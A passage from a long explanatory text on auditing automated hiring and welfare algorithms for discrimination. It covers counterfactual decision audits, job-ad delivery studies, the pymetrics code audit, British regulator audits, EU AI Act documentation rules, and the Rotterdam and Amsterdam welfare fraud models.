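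Psychologists measure this kind of reliability by the correlation between repeated measurements. Rhea and colleagues cite a standard textbook that recommends a correlation of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, for tests used to make decisions about individuals. They concluded that neither system was a valid test. A test that gives unstable results can't accurately measure a stable trait. Stability alone doesn't prove accuracy, though, because a program that gave every applicant the same score would also be stable.

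### Auditing a single decision

A rejected applicant wants to know whether their own application would have succeeded if they had belonged to another group, and an average gap can't answer that. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a test that takes two queries per decision. The auditor scores the application as it stands, replaces the protected traits and details closely linked to them with those of the advantaged group, and scores it again. The shift is

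Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′),

where s is the system's score, x the original application and x′ the altered one. Suppose the threshold is 60 and an applicant scores 57 as herself and 62 with the altered details. Her Δ is −5, and the change reverses her rejection. Another applicant might also have a Δ of −5 but score only 40, in which case the system would reject him either way. The method flags only decisions that change.

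Barach tested the method on models built from census incomes and reoffending data, not on a real hiring system. On the census data, a reviewer who checked the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest would find 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% if the reviewer chose cases by group membership. However, Barach counts people as harmed if changing their protected details reverses their rejection, which the method's two queries directly reveal. The result therefore shows that the method finds such reversals efficiently, but not that it finds every unfair decision.

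The auditor also has to decide which details to replace. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between the groups' selection rates but did not close it, because details that Barach had counted as merit were correlated with group membership. Another problem is that a language model's scores may vary between readings. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A shift of 5 points would then be convincing, but a shift of 2 could easily be chance, so the auditor would need to repeat both queries several times.

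### Test accounts and paid advertisements

Many systems have no API that outsiders can use, so auditors act as customers. Privacy International's employer accounts let it see the scores directly. An auditor who applies as a job seeker sees only whether somebody responds, which both software and people may have influenced. Applying this way is also laborious. Kline and colleagues had to monitor telephone numbers and email addresses for their fictitious applicants, and they dropped some companies from later rounds because of new technical barriers on the job portals.

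Auditors can also test advertising platforms, because anyone can buy an advertisement and see a report on its audience. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran job advertisements on Facebook at the same time, with the same target audience and budget. Facebook's software selected which members of that audience saw each one. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the advertisements were 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

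Facebook reported the audience's sex and region but not its race. The researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which list race, to build target lists with white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, so they could infer the audience's racial mix from the regional figures. The researchers also ran advertisements with images that were too transparent for people to see but that software could still read. The audiences were still skewed, so people's reactions to the images could not have been the only cause.

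The software may have produced these results by responding to qualifications, since more men than women have experience in the lumber industry. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, controlled for this by pairing jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differ in gender balance. Domino's and Instacart both recruit delivery drivers, for example, but Domino's drivers were overwhelmingly men and Instacart's included many more women. If the software considered only qualifications, the two advertisements should have reached similar audiences, but on Facebook the Domino's advertisement reached a larger share of men than Instacart's did. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

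In 2022, Facebook's owner Meta settled a US Justice Department case about housing advertisements. It agreed to build a system that compares the people who see an advertisement with those eligible to see it and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. Meta said it would extend the system to job and credit advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana and colleagues, 2025) found that the system reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement covered only the United States. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements to Dutch users discriminated by sex.

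### Testing without permission

Most websites' terms of use forbid false profiles, and many forbid automated queries. An auditor who breaks these terms risks losing the account or being sued for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with data from volunteers.

In the United States, auditors have also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Researchers who wanted to test hiring websites with fictitious accounts challenged the law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court held that breaking a website's terms was not in itself a crime under the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly, holding that people exceed authorised access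 if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not if they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The Court did not settle whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute people merely for breaking terms of use.

These decisions reduce the risk of prosecution, but companies can still sue for breach of contract. In the dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, an appeals court held in 2022 that collecting public profiles probably did not violate the Act. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through fake accounts. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers a right to some data from very large platforms, but it doesn't cover the screening software that employers buy.

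Auditors may also be unable to take their findings to court. Kline and colleagues note that the legal standing of organisations that test employers this way is unresolved. But an employer who treats a fictitious applicant differently because of race has nominally broken the law, and the results can help regulators decide whom to investigate.

### What a change of name can miss

Names signal social class as well as race. If the distinctively Black names in a test are more common in poorer families, a gap in results might reflect prejudice against the poor. Kline and colleagues checked for this by comparing names within each racial group, since family background varies among those names too. They found no significant differences in contact rates between individual first names or surnames. That suggests employers were responding mainly to race, although such a test can miss small differences.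 The finding may not apply to language models, which may react to names differently from people.

Other signals can help, but they also carry other information. In one test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and made each candidate a member of a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. The models favoured candidates linked to the Black colleges. Because a college also signals prestige, the researchers used separate texts to find how the models represented race internally, then neutralised that representation. The gap shrank considerably, which is good evidence that race contributed to it, but this test requires more than black-box access.

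More seriously, a paired test misses bias that works through experience or schooling. A program that deletes names before scoring will show a gap of zero in any name test, provided its scores are repeatable. It may still give lower scores to people with career breaks, which are more common among women, or to people who attended certain schools. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals from their 801 real applications, and the groups' impact ratios hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict the applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what remained.

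Auditors can respond by changing those details too, for instance by adding a career break to one of two identical résumés. The test then measures how much the break hurts an applicant's chances. But a career break, unlike a name, might be relevant to the job, and the test can't show whether it is. To judge that, the auditor needs to know why the developers included career breaks as an input and what evidence they had that breaks predict job performance.

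## Reading documents and code: how a system was designed

To find out why a hiring model gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks, an auditor has to read the developers' documentation, inspect their code and question their staff.

### What the auditor looks for

The auditor begins with the system's purpose and its target, the quantity the model learned to predict. The purpose and target often differ. An employer may want good salespeople but have data only on each person's total sales. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* uses this example and notes that sales may depend more on the leads a person receives than on ability. If managers give men the better leads, a model that predicts sales accurately will favour men.

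The auditor then asks where the data came from, who labelled it, whom it leaves out and how the developers cleaned it. The developers also had to choose a measure of fairness, the groups to compare and a threshold, and they should have recorded their reasons because the measures conflict. Test records should show which versions the developers tested before release, on whose data, and what they did with those that failed. The auditor also needs to know who can override the results, for example by releasing a model that failed or by changing the cutoff for one customer.

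Documents alone are weak evidence, because staff may not follow their own procedures. Brookings advises auditors not to assume good faith, and to examine data, code or models directly. When the consultancy ORCAA audited the hiring company HireVue, it read HireVue's documents on one assessment, concluded that the assessment met the legal standard, and discussed possible improvements with staff and outside groups. It did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models. According to Brookings, HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release.

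### Datasheets and model cards

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, proposed the datasheet with colleagues in 2018. In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset answer questions such as why they made it, who it describes, how they collected and labelled it, and which uses they advise against. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card a year later. A full card gives the model's intended uses, its training and test data, and its error rates for each group, including combined groups such as darker-skinned women. If IBM had published such a card in 2017, based on a balanced test set, its customers would have known about the errors reported in *Gender Shades*.

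Most cards are far less complete. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often. They filled in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often, although a fairness auditor needs the last two most.

Those cards are public and describe shared models, but companies that sell hiring software usually keep their documents private. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, read some of these private documents. Its *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that several vendors had no record of how they had weighed competing aims, such as accuracy against ease of explanation. One vendor had recorded its main design decisions but in some cases had then done something different, so an auditor who read only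 the documents would have described parts of the system incorrectly.

### How pymetrics built a hiring model

In 2020 the American start-up pymetrics let computer scientists from Northeastern University examine the code behind its hiring tests. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe what they believe may be the first publicly documented fairness audit by outsiders working with a willing company. pymetrics built a separate model for each job:

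1. An analyst asked the employer what the job involved and how it measured performance.
2. Some of the employer's best performers in that job, typically 50 to 100 people, played twelve short online games based on psychological experiments. These people were the "in group". The games produced 64 numbers, or features, describing how each person played.
3. pymetrics drew an "out group" from its database of more than 2 million past players, chosen to resemble likely applicants.
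4. A data scientist trained models to tell the two groups apart, trying many combinations of features.
5. The data scientist tested the models on a "bias group" of more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their sex and race, with equal numbers from each protected group.
6. pymetrics released the most accurate model that passed. Applicants then played the games, and the model usually labelled those above the 70th percentile "highly recommended", those between the 50th and 70th "recommended", and the rest "not recommended".

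To pass, a model needed an impact ratio above 0.8 at both percentiles, with sex and race tested separately. This test applied the four-fifths rule before release. Frida Polli, pymetrics' chief executive, had told Fortune (2019) that the rule should count as a "minimum standard for avoiding bias".

The system was designed to find applicants who resembled current staff whom the employer rated highly. If those ratings reflected favouritism, so did the choice of staff for the in group. The test on the bias group limited the gaps in pass rates, but it couldn't show whether the people who passed would do the job well.

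### Five questions and eight notebooks

Northeastern and pymetrics signed a contract in March 2020, and the audit took place that summer. The auditors asked five questions:

1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as the documentation describes, to the seven groups in the federal categories (two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups)?
2. Do the models use demographic data as an input?
3. Can corrupted or deliberately skewed training data get a biased model past the checks?
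4. Do safeguards prevent careless or malicious staff from releasing an unfair model?
5. Do any assumptions made in preparing the data cause the fairness test to fail or mislead?

pymetrics supplied eight notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results and written notes. One was the blank template that its data scientists filled in for each new client. Five came from recent projects that pymetrics had picked at random, and a sixth from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the fairness tests. The eighth came from another completed project and included all the data used to train and test the model. The auditors spent most of their time on that one. After finishing their analysis, they watched a pymetrics data scientist build and release a model, to confirm that the company really worked this way.

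Five random projects are a small sample. Five clean results rule out, with 95% confidence, only a fault that affects more than about 45% of projects. The auditors also had to trust pymetrics to draw the sample honestly. This matters little for the code that calculated the ratio, which was generally the same for every client, but it matters more for the steps that staff carried out by hand.

### What the auditors found

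The code calculated the ratio correctly for all seven groups, and the notebook displayed the results to the data scientist several times.

The in group and out group used for training contained no demographic data such as race or sex, and no obvious substitutes like postcodes. But the games still carried some of this information. In the project with full data, 30% to 47% of the features differed significantly between men and women, depending on the statistical test. A model could therefore favour one sex without any record of people's sex, and the bias group was meant to detect this.

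Because pymetrics used the bias group both to choose among candidate models and to approve the one it chose, that model's ratio probably looked better than it would have on new people. The effect should be small, since the group had more than 10,000 people.

To test the checks, the auditors imagined a dishonest client who wanted a biased model. They built in-groups (the samples of "good employees" used to train the model) with, for example, too many white men. Sometimes the software found no model that satisfied the rule, and the process stopped; at other times it found one. The auditors counted both outcomes as failed attacks, which is reasonable if the only aim is to keep the ratio above 0.8. But it means that a model trained on a deliberately distorted sample could pass. The imagined attacker also could not alter the bias group, on which the whole check depends.

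The safeguards against staff were weaker. The software did not prevent a data scientist from training a model, skipping the fairness test and uploading the model for use with real applicants. The system that received the model did not repeat the test, because pymetrics assumed its data scientists were trustworthy. Instead, the data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, copy in figures such as each group's pass rate, and explain any significant departure from the usual process. A second data scientist then reviewed the checklist and the notebook.

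Wilson and colleagues judged this a reasonable level of protection, since a malicious release would need two people to collude. They describe how the review was meant to work but don't report comparing completed checklists with the models. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the auditors' report to the company, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues argue that software constraints on the data scientist's work would be very hard to build. Recalculating the ratio automatically when someone uploaded a model would have been a simpler safeguard. It would have required only the model and the bias group, and pymetrics had already published its testing code.

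The most technical part of the audit concerned how pymetrics handled missing data. Players sometimes skip part of a game or lose their connection, which leaves gaps in their data. The company filled each gap with the median, the middle value among all players. Black players had more gaps than other groups, and groups differed in how they played, so this method could have distorted the fairness test.

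The auditors took 8,120 players with complete data, deleted between 10% and 50% of the values, and tried seven ways of filling the gaps. Using the median reproduced the original data least accurately. They then recalculated the pass rates for pymetrics' chosen model, using better methods to fill the gaps in the bias group. The model still passed the four-fifths rule at every cutoff up to the 80th percentile, so pymetrics' crude method had not concealed a failure, at least for this model. The auditors did not report a pass at any stricter cutoff, such as the one a client would use if it interviewed only the top 10% of applicants. An auditor with only an API would have had no reason to check how pymetrics filled the gaps.

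The auditors could not establish whether the bias group resembled real applicants. Its members were past applicants to pymetrics' clients who had chosen to state their race and sex. Pymetrics' own study of four clients offers some reassurance, as it found that people in every demographic group were more willing to give these details to pymetrics than to the employer.

### What the audit left out

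Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits of the audit. They had agreed beforehand not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or its demographic categories, and not to examine combined groups such as Black women. They also left out the yearly tests that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use, and they could not say whether their findings applied to models customised for particular clients.

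As with face analysis, testing sex and race separately can hide a disparity. Suppose a model passes 50% of white men, 60% of white women, 60% of Black men and 40% of Black women, and the four groups are the same size. Then 55% of men and 50% of women pass, a ratio of 0.91. The rates for white and Black people are also 55% and 50%. But Black women pass at only 0.67 times the rate of white women and Black men.

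According to the pymetrics audit paper, the company was interested in studying combined groups, but regulators don't recognise them. If the company chose a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations, it could face a legal challenge. That risk is a reason not to adjust the models, but not a reason to avoid measuring and publishing the ratios. The claim about regulators is too strong, since the EEOC's 2006 guidance on race discrimination treated discrimination based on race and sex together as unlawful.

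Companies sometimes prefer not to measure such things. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, says companies usually decline to hire her because their lawyers fear she will find a problem that the company can't fix and could then no longer plausibly deny knowing about. There is no evidence that pymetrics limited the audit for this reason, but an agreed scope can protect any company in this way.

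The auditors also did not examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job, which they considered beyond their expertise as computer scientists. pymetrics showed them a confidential presentation of its own validation studies, and they urged the company to publish the results. If the games don't predict performance, equal pass rates only mean that an arbitrary test selects from every group at the same rate. The model in the project with full data had an AUC of 0.72, meaning roughly that it ranked a member of the in group above a member of the out group 72% of the time. This measures how well the model identified people who resemble current staff, not how well high scorers later performed.

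This omission is common. *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, by Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, argues that audits of hiring tools often compare results between groups without examining the assumptions behind the tool's claims. Sloane's *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* warns that an audit can legitimise a technology based on "dangerous pseudoscience". The pymetrics audit shows neither that the games were pseudoscience nor, despite the "passed" result, that they worked.

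### Payment, publication and authorship

pymetrics paid for the audit. The money went to Northeastern University as a grant, in instalments over the summer, and the university had received all of it before the auditors delivered their findings. pymetrics also supplied the computing power. It knew that the auditors would examine how it built and tested models, and that they might use invented data, but they did not tell it which tests they would run.

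The auditors could publish unfavourable results, but they had to give pymetrics 30 days' private notice of any problem. The company could review their documents, though the auditors had the final say over the text. Its source code, data and internal manuals remained confidential. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson has published the contract, the budget, and an agreement in which he promised not to work for pymetrics' competitors.

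The auditors had considered working unpaid, but feared that this would set a precedent under which only people with other income could audit companies, and that it would exploit the graduate students on the team. Pymetrics paid before delivery, so it couldn't withhold the money if it disliked the findings, but paying in advance doesn't remove an auditor's interest in future work. Brookings regards financial dependence on clients as a basic weakness of commercial auditing, and notes that the Northeastern researchers had other means of support.

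Security researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw privately, so that attackers can't exploit it before the company repairs it. This reasoning applies less well to fairness. Applicants already rejected by a faulty model gain nothing from a private repair, and they can't complain about a fault they haven't heard of. The delay in this case was short, and the auditors could publish afterwards.

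The joint authorship of the 2021 paper is harder to defend. The four auditors alone wrote the report to pymetrics, but the paper has eight authors, four of whom, including Polli, worked for the company. According to the paper, the employees contributed to its background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results.

The two documents nevertheless differ on one finding. In the auditors' report, a model trained with a better method for filling gaps had a significantly higher fairness ratio at the 80th percentile than pymetrics' own model, but it recognised only 68% of the in group, compared with 75%. The joint paper omits these figures for brevity and states that the auditors found no alternative that outperformed the original in fairness or predictive performance. That statement may mean that no model was clearly better on both counts, but readers of the paper alone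 would not learn that a fairer model existed.

In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) treat the paper as an example of research with a conflict of interest. They object to the funding, the limits on scope and the four company authors. They also note that Wilson sat on the executive committee of the conference that accepted the paper, and that pymetrics advertised its product as "independently audited". They cite medical research in which company-funded studies favour the sponsor more often, even when the methods are sound, because of selective publication and biased interpretation.

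Young and colleagues doubt that the auditors and pymetrics would have submitted their joint paper if the results had contradicted the company's claims. The contract partly answers this, since it let the auditors publish a failure on their own. But the two sides agreed to write the joint paper only after the audit had ended, when both knew the result. The criticism of the audit's scope is stronger. All five questions concerned whether pymetrics kept its promise to satisfy the four-fifths rule, not whether that was the right promise. The finding that the code worked as described is credible because outsiders read the code and tried to break it, but an advertisement that calls the product "independently audited" implies a broader verdict.

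Pymetrics could use the word "audit" because no agreed standard prevented it. Ryan Carrier directs ForHumanity, which launched a certification course for auditors. He argues in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that the reports from pymetrics and HireVue are not audits.

### The British regulator's audits

A regulator doesn't need the vendor's money and can choose its own questions. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited companies that develop or provide recruitment software in the United Kingdom. The products ranged from tools that search for potential candidates to games much like pymetrics's. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows the ICO to compel an audit, but these companies agreed to take part.

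The ICO examined the same areas at every company. Its staff read policies, design documents and system specifications, and interviewed the people responsible for privacy and for the technology. They did not report running the tools, so the evidence about how the tools behaved came mainly from the companies. The ICO was checking compliance with data protection law, which requires fair processing but covers much more than discrimination.

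Many vendors tested for bias, often with the four-fifths rule as a minimum, and could show that they had changed their tools in response. Others removed demographic details and close substitutes from the inputs instead of measuring the results. One vendor had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on the tool being "at least better than random". The ICO noted that this tool only gave indicative grades to human recruiters, and that this standard would usually be too low for a tool that made decisions alone.

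The most important finding for fairness audits was that several vendors tested for bias without asking candidates for their sex or ethnicity, and instead guessed it from their names or applications. They could guess only broad categories, and generally couldn't show that the guesses were accurate enough. Wrong guesses can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group and 35% of another, a ratio of 0.70. If the groups are equal in size and the vendor wrongly assigns a fifth of each to the other, the measured rates become 47% and 38%, a ratio of 0.81, and the tool appears to pass.

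The guesses were often unlawful too. An inferred ethnicity is legally sensitive personal data even if it is wrong, and many candidates did not know the vendor had inferred theirs. The ICO recommended asking candidates in an optional survey instead, as pymetrics did.

An outside test can miss a serious problem, as one company in the report shows. The company sold a tool for searching a large database of potential candidates. It had not tested the tool for bias itself, but an external organisation had tested it for adverse impact, using only artificial data. The company also guessed each candidate's sex and ethnicity and let recruiters filter people in or out by those guesses. A test on artificial profiles can compare how the search ranks different groups, but it doesn't show how recruiters use the filter. Anyone who read the product's specifications could see that the filter existed.

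The ICO made 296 recommendations. The companies fully accepted 97% of them, partially accepted 3% and rejected none. According to the report's summary, the companies accepted all of them, while the ICO's announcement (2024) more carefully describes them as accepted or partially accepted. The ICO later followed up with companies where serious risks remained and confirmed that they had started work on the changes. The high acceptance rate shows that the companies were willing to cooperate, but not whether the changes made the tools fairer. Companies that volunteer for an audit may also be more careful than those that don't.

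The published report doesn't name the vendors in its case studies, so an employer can't use it to choose between products, though the ICO published questions for employers to ask vendors. The ICO excluded tools that use generative AI, so the findings don't cover the language models that many recruiters have since adopted.

### What the EU AI Act will require

Pymetrics and the British vendors could have refused these audits or, in the British case, waited for the regulator to compel them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires the company that develops a "high-risk" system, which the Act calls the provider, to prepare technical documentation before selling it. High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants, assessing credit and deciding who gets public benefits.

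Article 11 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act specify what a system's technical documentation must contain. The provider must describe the system's intended purpose, its main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the system is meant to optimise. It must also explain where the training data came from and how it was selected, labelled and cleaned, using datasheets where relevant. The documentation must cover human oversight and include signed and dated test reports and the measures used to detect possible discriminatory effects. The provider must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market.

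The documentation is for national authorities, not the public. Under Article 74, the authorities that supervise the market get full access to it and to the training and test data, where appropriate through an API. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. This is a compromise with Google's lobbying position, since code is a last resort but remains available. Providers of hiring software normally check their own compliance before sale, with no outside auditor. The Act therefore lets authorities audit the design process but does not guarantee that an audit will take place.

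These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that the burden on companies was heavier than expected partly because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It also simplifies the documentation for small and some medium-sized companies.

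The same law lets more organisations use real sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards, if they needed it for this purpose. The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems. An employer could therefore use sensitive data about its own applicants to test a vendor's product for bias, where that is strictly necessary.

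As adopted in 2024, the Act generally exempted high-risk systems already on the market when its documentation duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. The vendor of an old hiring tool may therefore never have had to write the documentation an auditor asks for.

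## Testing with the training data and in a live trial: Dutch and Spanish public agencies

Auditors who get data as well as documents can measure how a system treats each group. Public agencies rarely share this data, because it describes people on benefits or looking for work, and European privacy law protects it. Outsiders nevertheless obtained some in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Barcelona.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

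Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a machine learning model, first built by the consultancy Accenture, to help choose whom to investigate for fraud. The model gave each recipient a risk score from 0 to 1. People with scores in the top tenth risked an investigation, in which investigators could check their bank statements or search their homes. The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that funds journalism, reports that Accenture promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" and that a Rotterdam alderman denied that the algorithm's input or output was biased.

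Journalists set out to test these claims. *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine Wired, made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. The city also handed over the list of variables, its own performance evaluations and, when it faced possible court action, the model itself.

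Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. But the charts' source code contained the data, row by row, for 12,707 people whom the city had previously investigated, though without names or postcodes. Rotterdam called this a mistake and asked the journalists to delete the data. They decided to keep it until publication, relying on exemptions for journalism in European law. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) points out that the public had by then waited six years for a full picture of the system.

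With the model and the data, Lighthouse Reports could test each of the 315 variables in two ways. The journalists compared the share of each group that scored above the cutoff for the top tenth. They also ran a paired test on the real records. To test the effect of sex, they made two copies of the dataset, recorded everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. They had to keep the altered records consistent. For example, a person recorded as a parent must have at least one child. They found more than 130 such rules in the code and data.

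The two tests often gave different results. In the simple comparison, parents were over-represented in the top tenth by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the parents' disadvantage came from other characteristics associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only sex from male to female raised the score by almost 0.02. Other differences between men's and women's records had offset part of this effect in the simple comparison.

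The journalists repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones, in case the model behaved unusually on the people in its training data. On these records, the model flagged men slightly more often than women, but recording a person as a woman still raised their score. An auditor who saw only the numbers of men and women flagged would have concluded that the model slightly favoured women.

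The largest effects came from language and age. When the journalists recorded everyone as struggling with Dutch, 2.2 times as many people crossed the cutoff as when they recorded everyone as proficient. Age influenced the score more than any other variable, and young people scored higher. People under 27 make up nearly 7% of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative dataset of this size would have included about 880 of them, but this one included 52.

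### What the documents would have shown

An auditor could have suspected much of this from the documents. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam could have identified the biases before using the model by examining its variables in the light of Dutch welfare history. These included sex, parenthood, neighbourhood and about 20 measures of language. Rotterdam's Court of Audit had already concluded that the model could take ethnic background into account indirectly, through variables such as low literacy. Questions in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, cited this conclusion in 2021.

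The list of variables is a good reason to suspect bias, but it doesn't show which variables matter or in which direction. For example, whether a person was single had little effect on the score, while the length of their current or last relationship had a clear effect. Speakers of Turkish, like speakers of Dutch, were under-represented among the high scores. The list also couldn't have shown that the data included only 52 people under 27.

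The code and documents revealed other faults that a comparison of groups would have missed. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), 54 of the variables came from caseworkers' subjective assessments. The model received any written comment as a 1 and a blank field as a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect. The code also included a test for over-represented groups. An auditor might have assumed that the city ran this test, but the city said it never had. It had run similar tests, found that some groups were over-represented, removed some variables, and kept using the model.

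The leaked data did not include the results of the investigations, so the journalists couldn't calculate error rates for any group. They could show that the model gave young people higher scores, but not whether young people broke the rules more often. The results might not have settled this either, because the city had chosen some of the 12,707 people at random and others because of anonymous tips or campaigns against particular groups. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. If tips uncover more violations than random checks, and more of the tips concern women, a model trained on the results will associate women with fraud even if men break the rules just as often.

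Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, more than a year before the journalists published their report, although some later accounts, including van Schie and colleagues' chapter, say that the city dropped it because of the report. The Pulitzer Center attributes the suspension to outside auditors, who warned that some of the data risked producing biased results and that citizens couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

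### Amsterdam's first model

Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could build such a system fairly. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications, a task caseworkers had done until then. The city hoped to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is the main article from an audit by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. It explains that Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from its inputs so that people can see what raised a score. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and none was a protected trait. If an application scored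 above 0.56, the city sent it for investigation.

The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

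Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
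| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

By the city's own measure, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, wrongly flagging them about 30% more often than Dutch applicants. The gap in false positive rates was even larger. By false discovery rate, however, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

Dividing each group's false positive share in the table by its false positive rate gives the share of its applications that did not deserve investigation, about 40% for non-Dutch and 53% for Dutch applicants. The base rates, meaning the shares that did deserve it, were therefore about 60% and 47%. The model flagged about 59% of these deserving cases among non-Dutch applicants and 44% among Dutch ones. It therefore flagged non-Dutch applicants more often both when investigation was deserved and when it was not, and the difference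 in base rates can't account for that.

The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Unusually, the city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes in the same way. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch applicants more often.

### Reweighting the training data

To reduce the gap between nationalities, the city changed how much each past case counted in training:

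1. The team sorted the past investigations into four classes, by nationality (Western or non-Western) and by outcome (worth investigating or not).
2. It gave extra weight to Western applicants who had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not.
3. It gave less weight to Western applicants who had not been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who had.
4. It retrained the model, which now lost more by getting a heavily weighted case wrong.

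In the usual version of this method, each class's weight is the number of cases it would contain if nationality and outcome were unrelated, divided by the number it actually contains. Suppose there are 500 Western and 500 non-Western applicants, and 200 of the Western and 300 of the non-Western ones were worth investigating. If nationality and outcome were unrelated, 250 in each group would have been worth investigating. The Western applicants who were worth investigating therefore get a weight of 250/200 = 1.25, and the non-Western ones 250/300 = 0.83. Among those who were not worth investigating, the Western applicants get 0.83 and the non-Western ones 1.25.

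After weighting, each group counts as if half its members were worth investigating. Features that stand in for nationality are then less useful to the model. The team must know each person's nationality to set the weights, but doesn't have to include it as an input to the model.

On the test data, the method gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, as the city wanted. Lighthouse Reports confirmed that the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had also closed. In the city's own tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, and the bias against men remained.

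The first model had already given full-time parents a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened the difference. The city hadn't noticed because it didn't consider whether applicants had children when it analyzed the model for bias. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fairness for narrower groups, such as women with a migration background.

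### The live trial

The city then piloted the reweighted model on real applicants. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, gives the dates as April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

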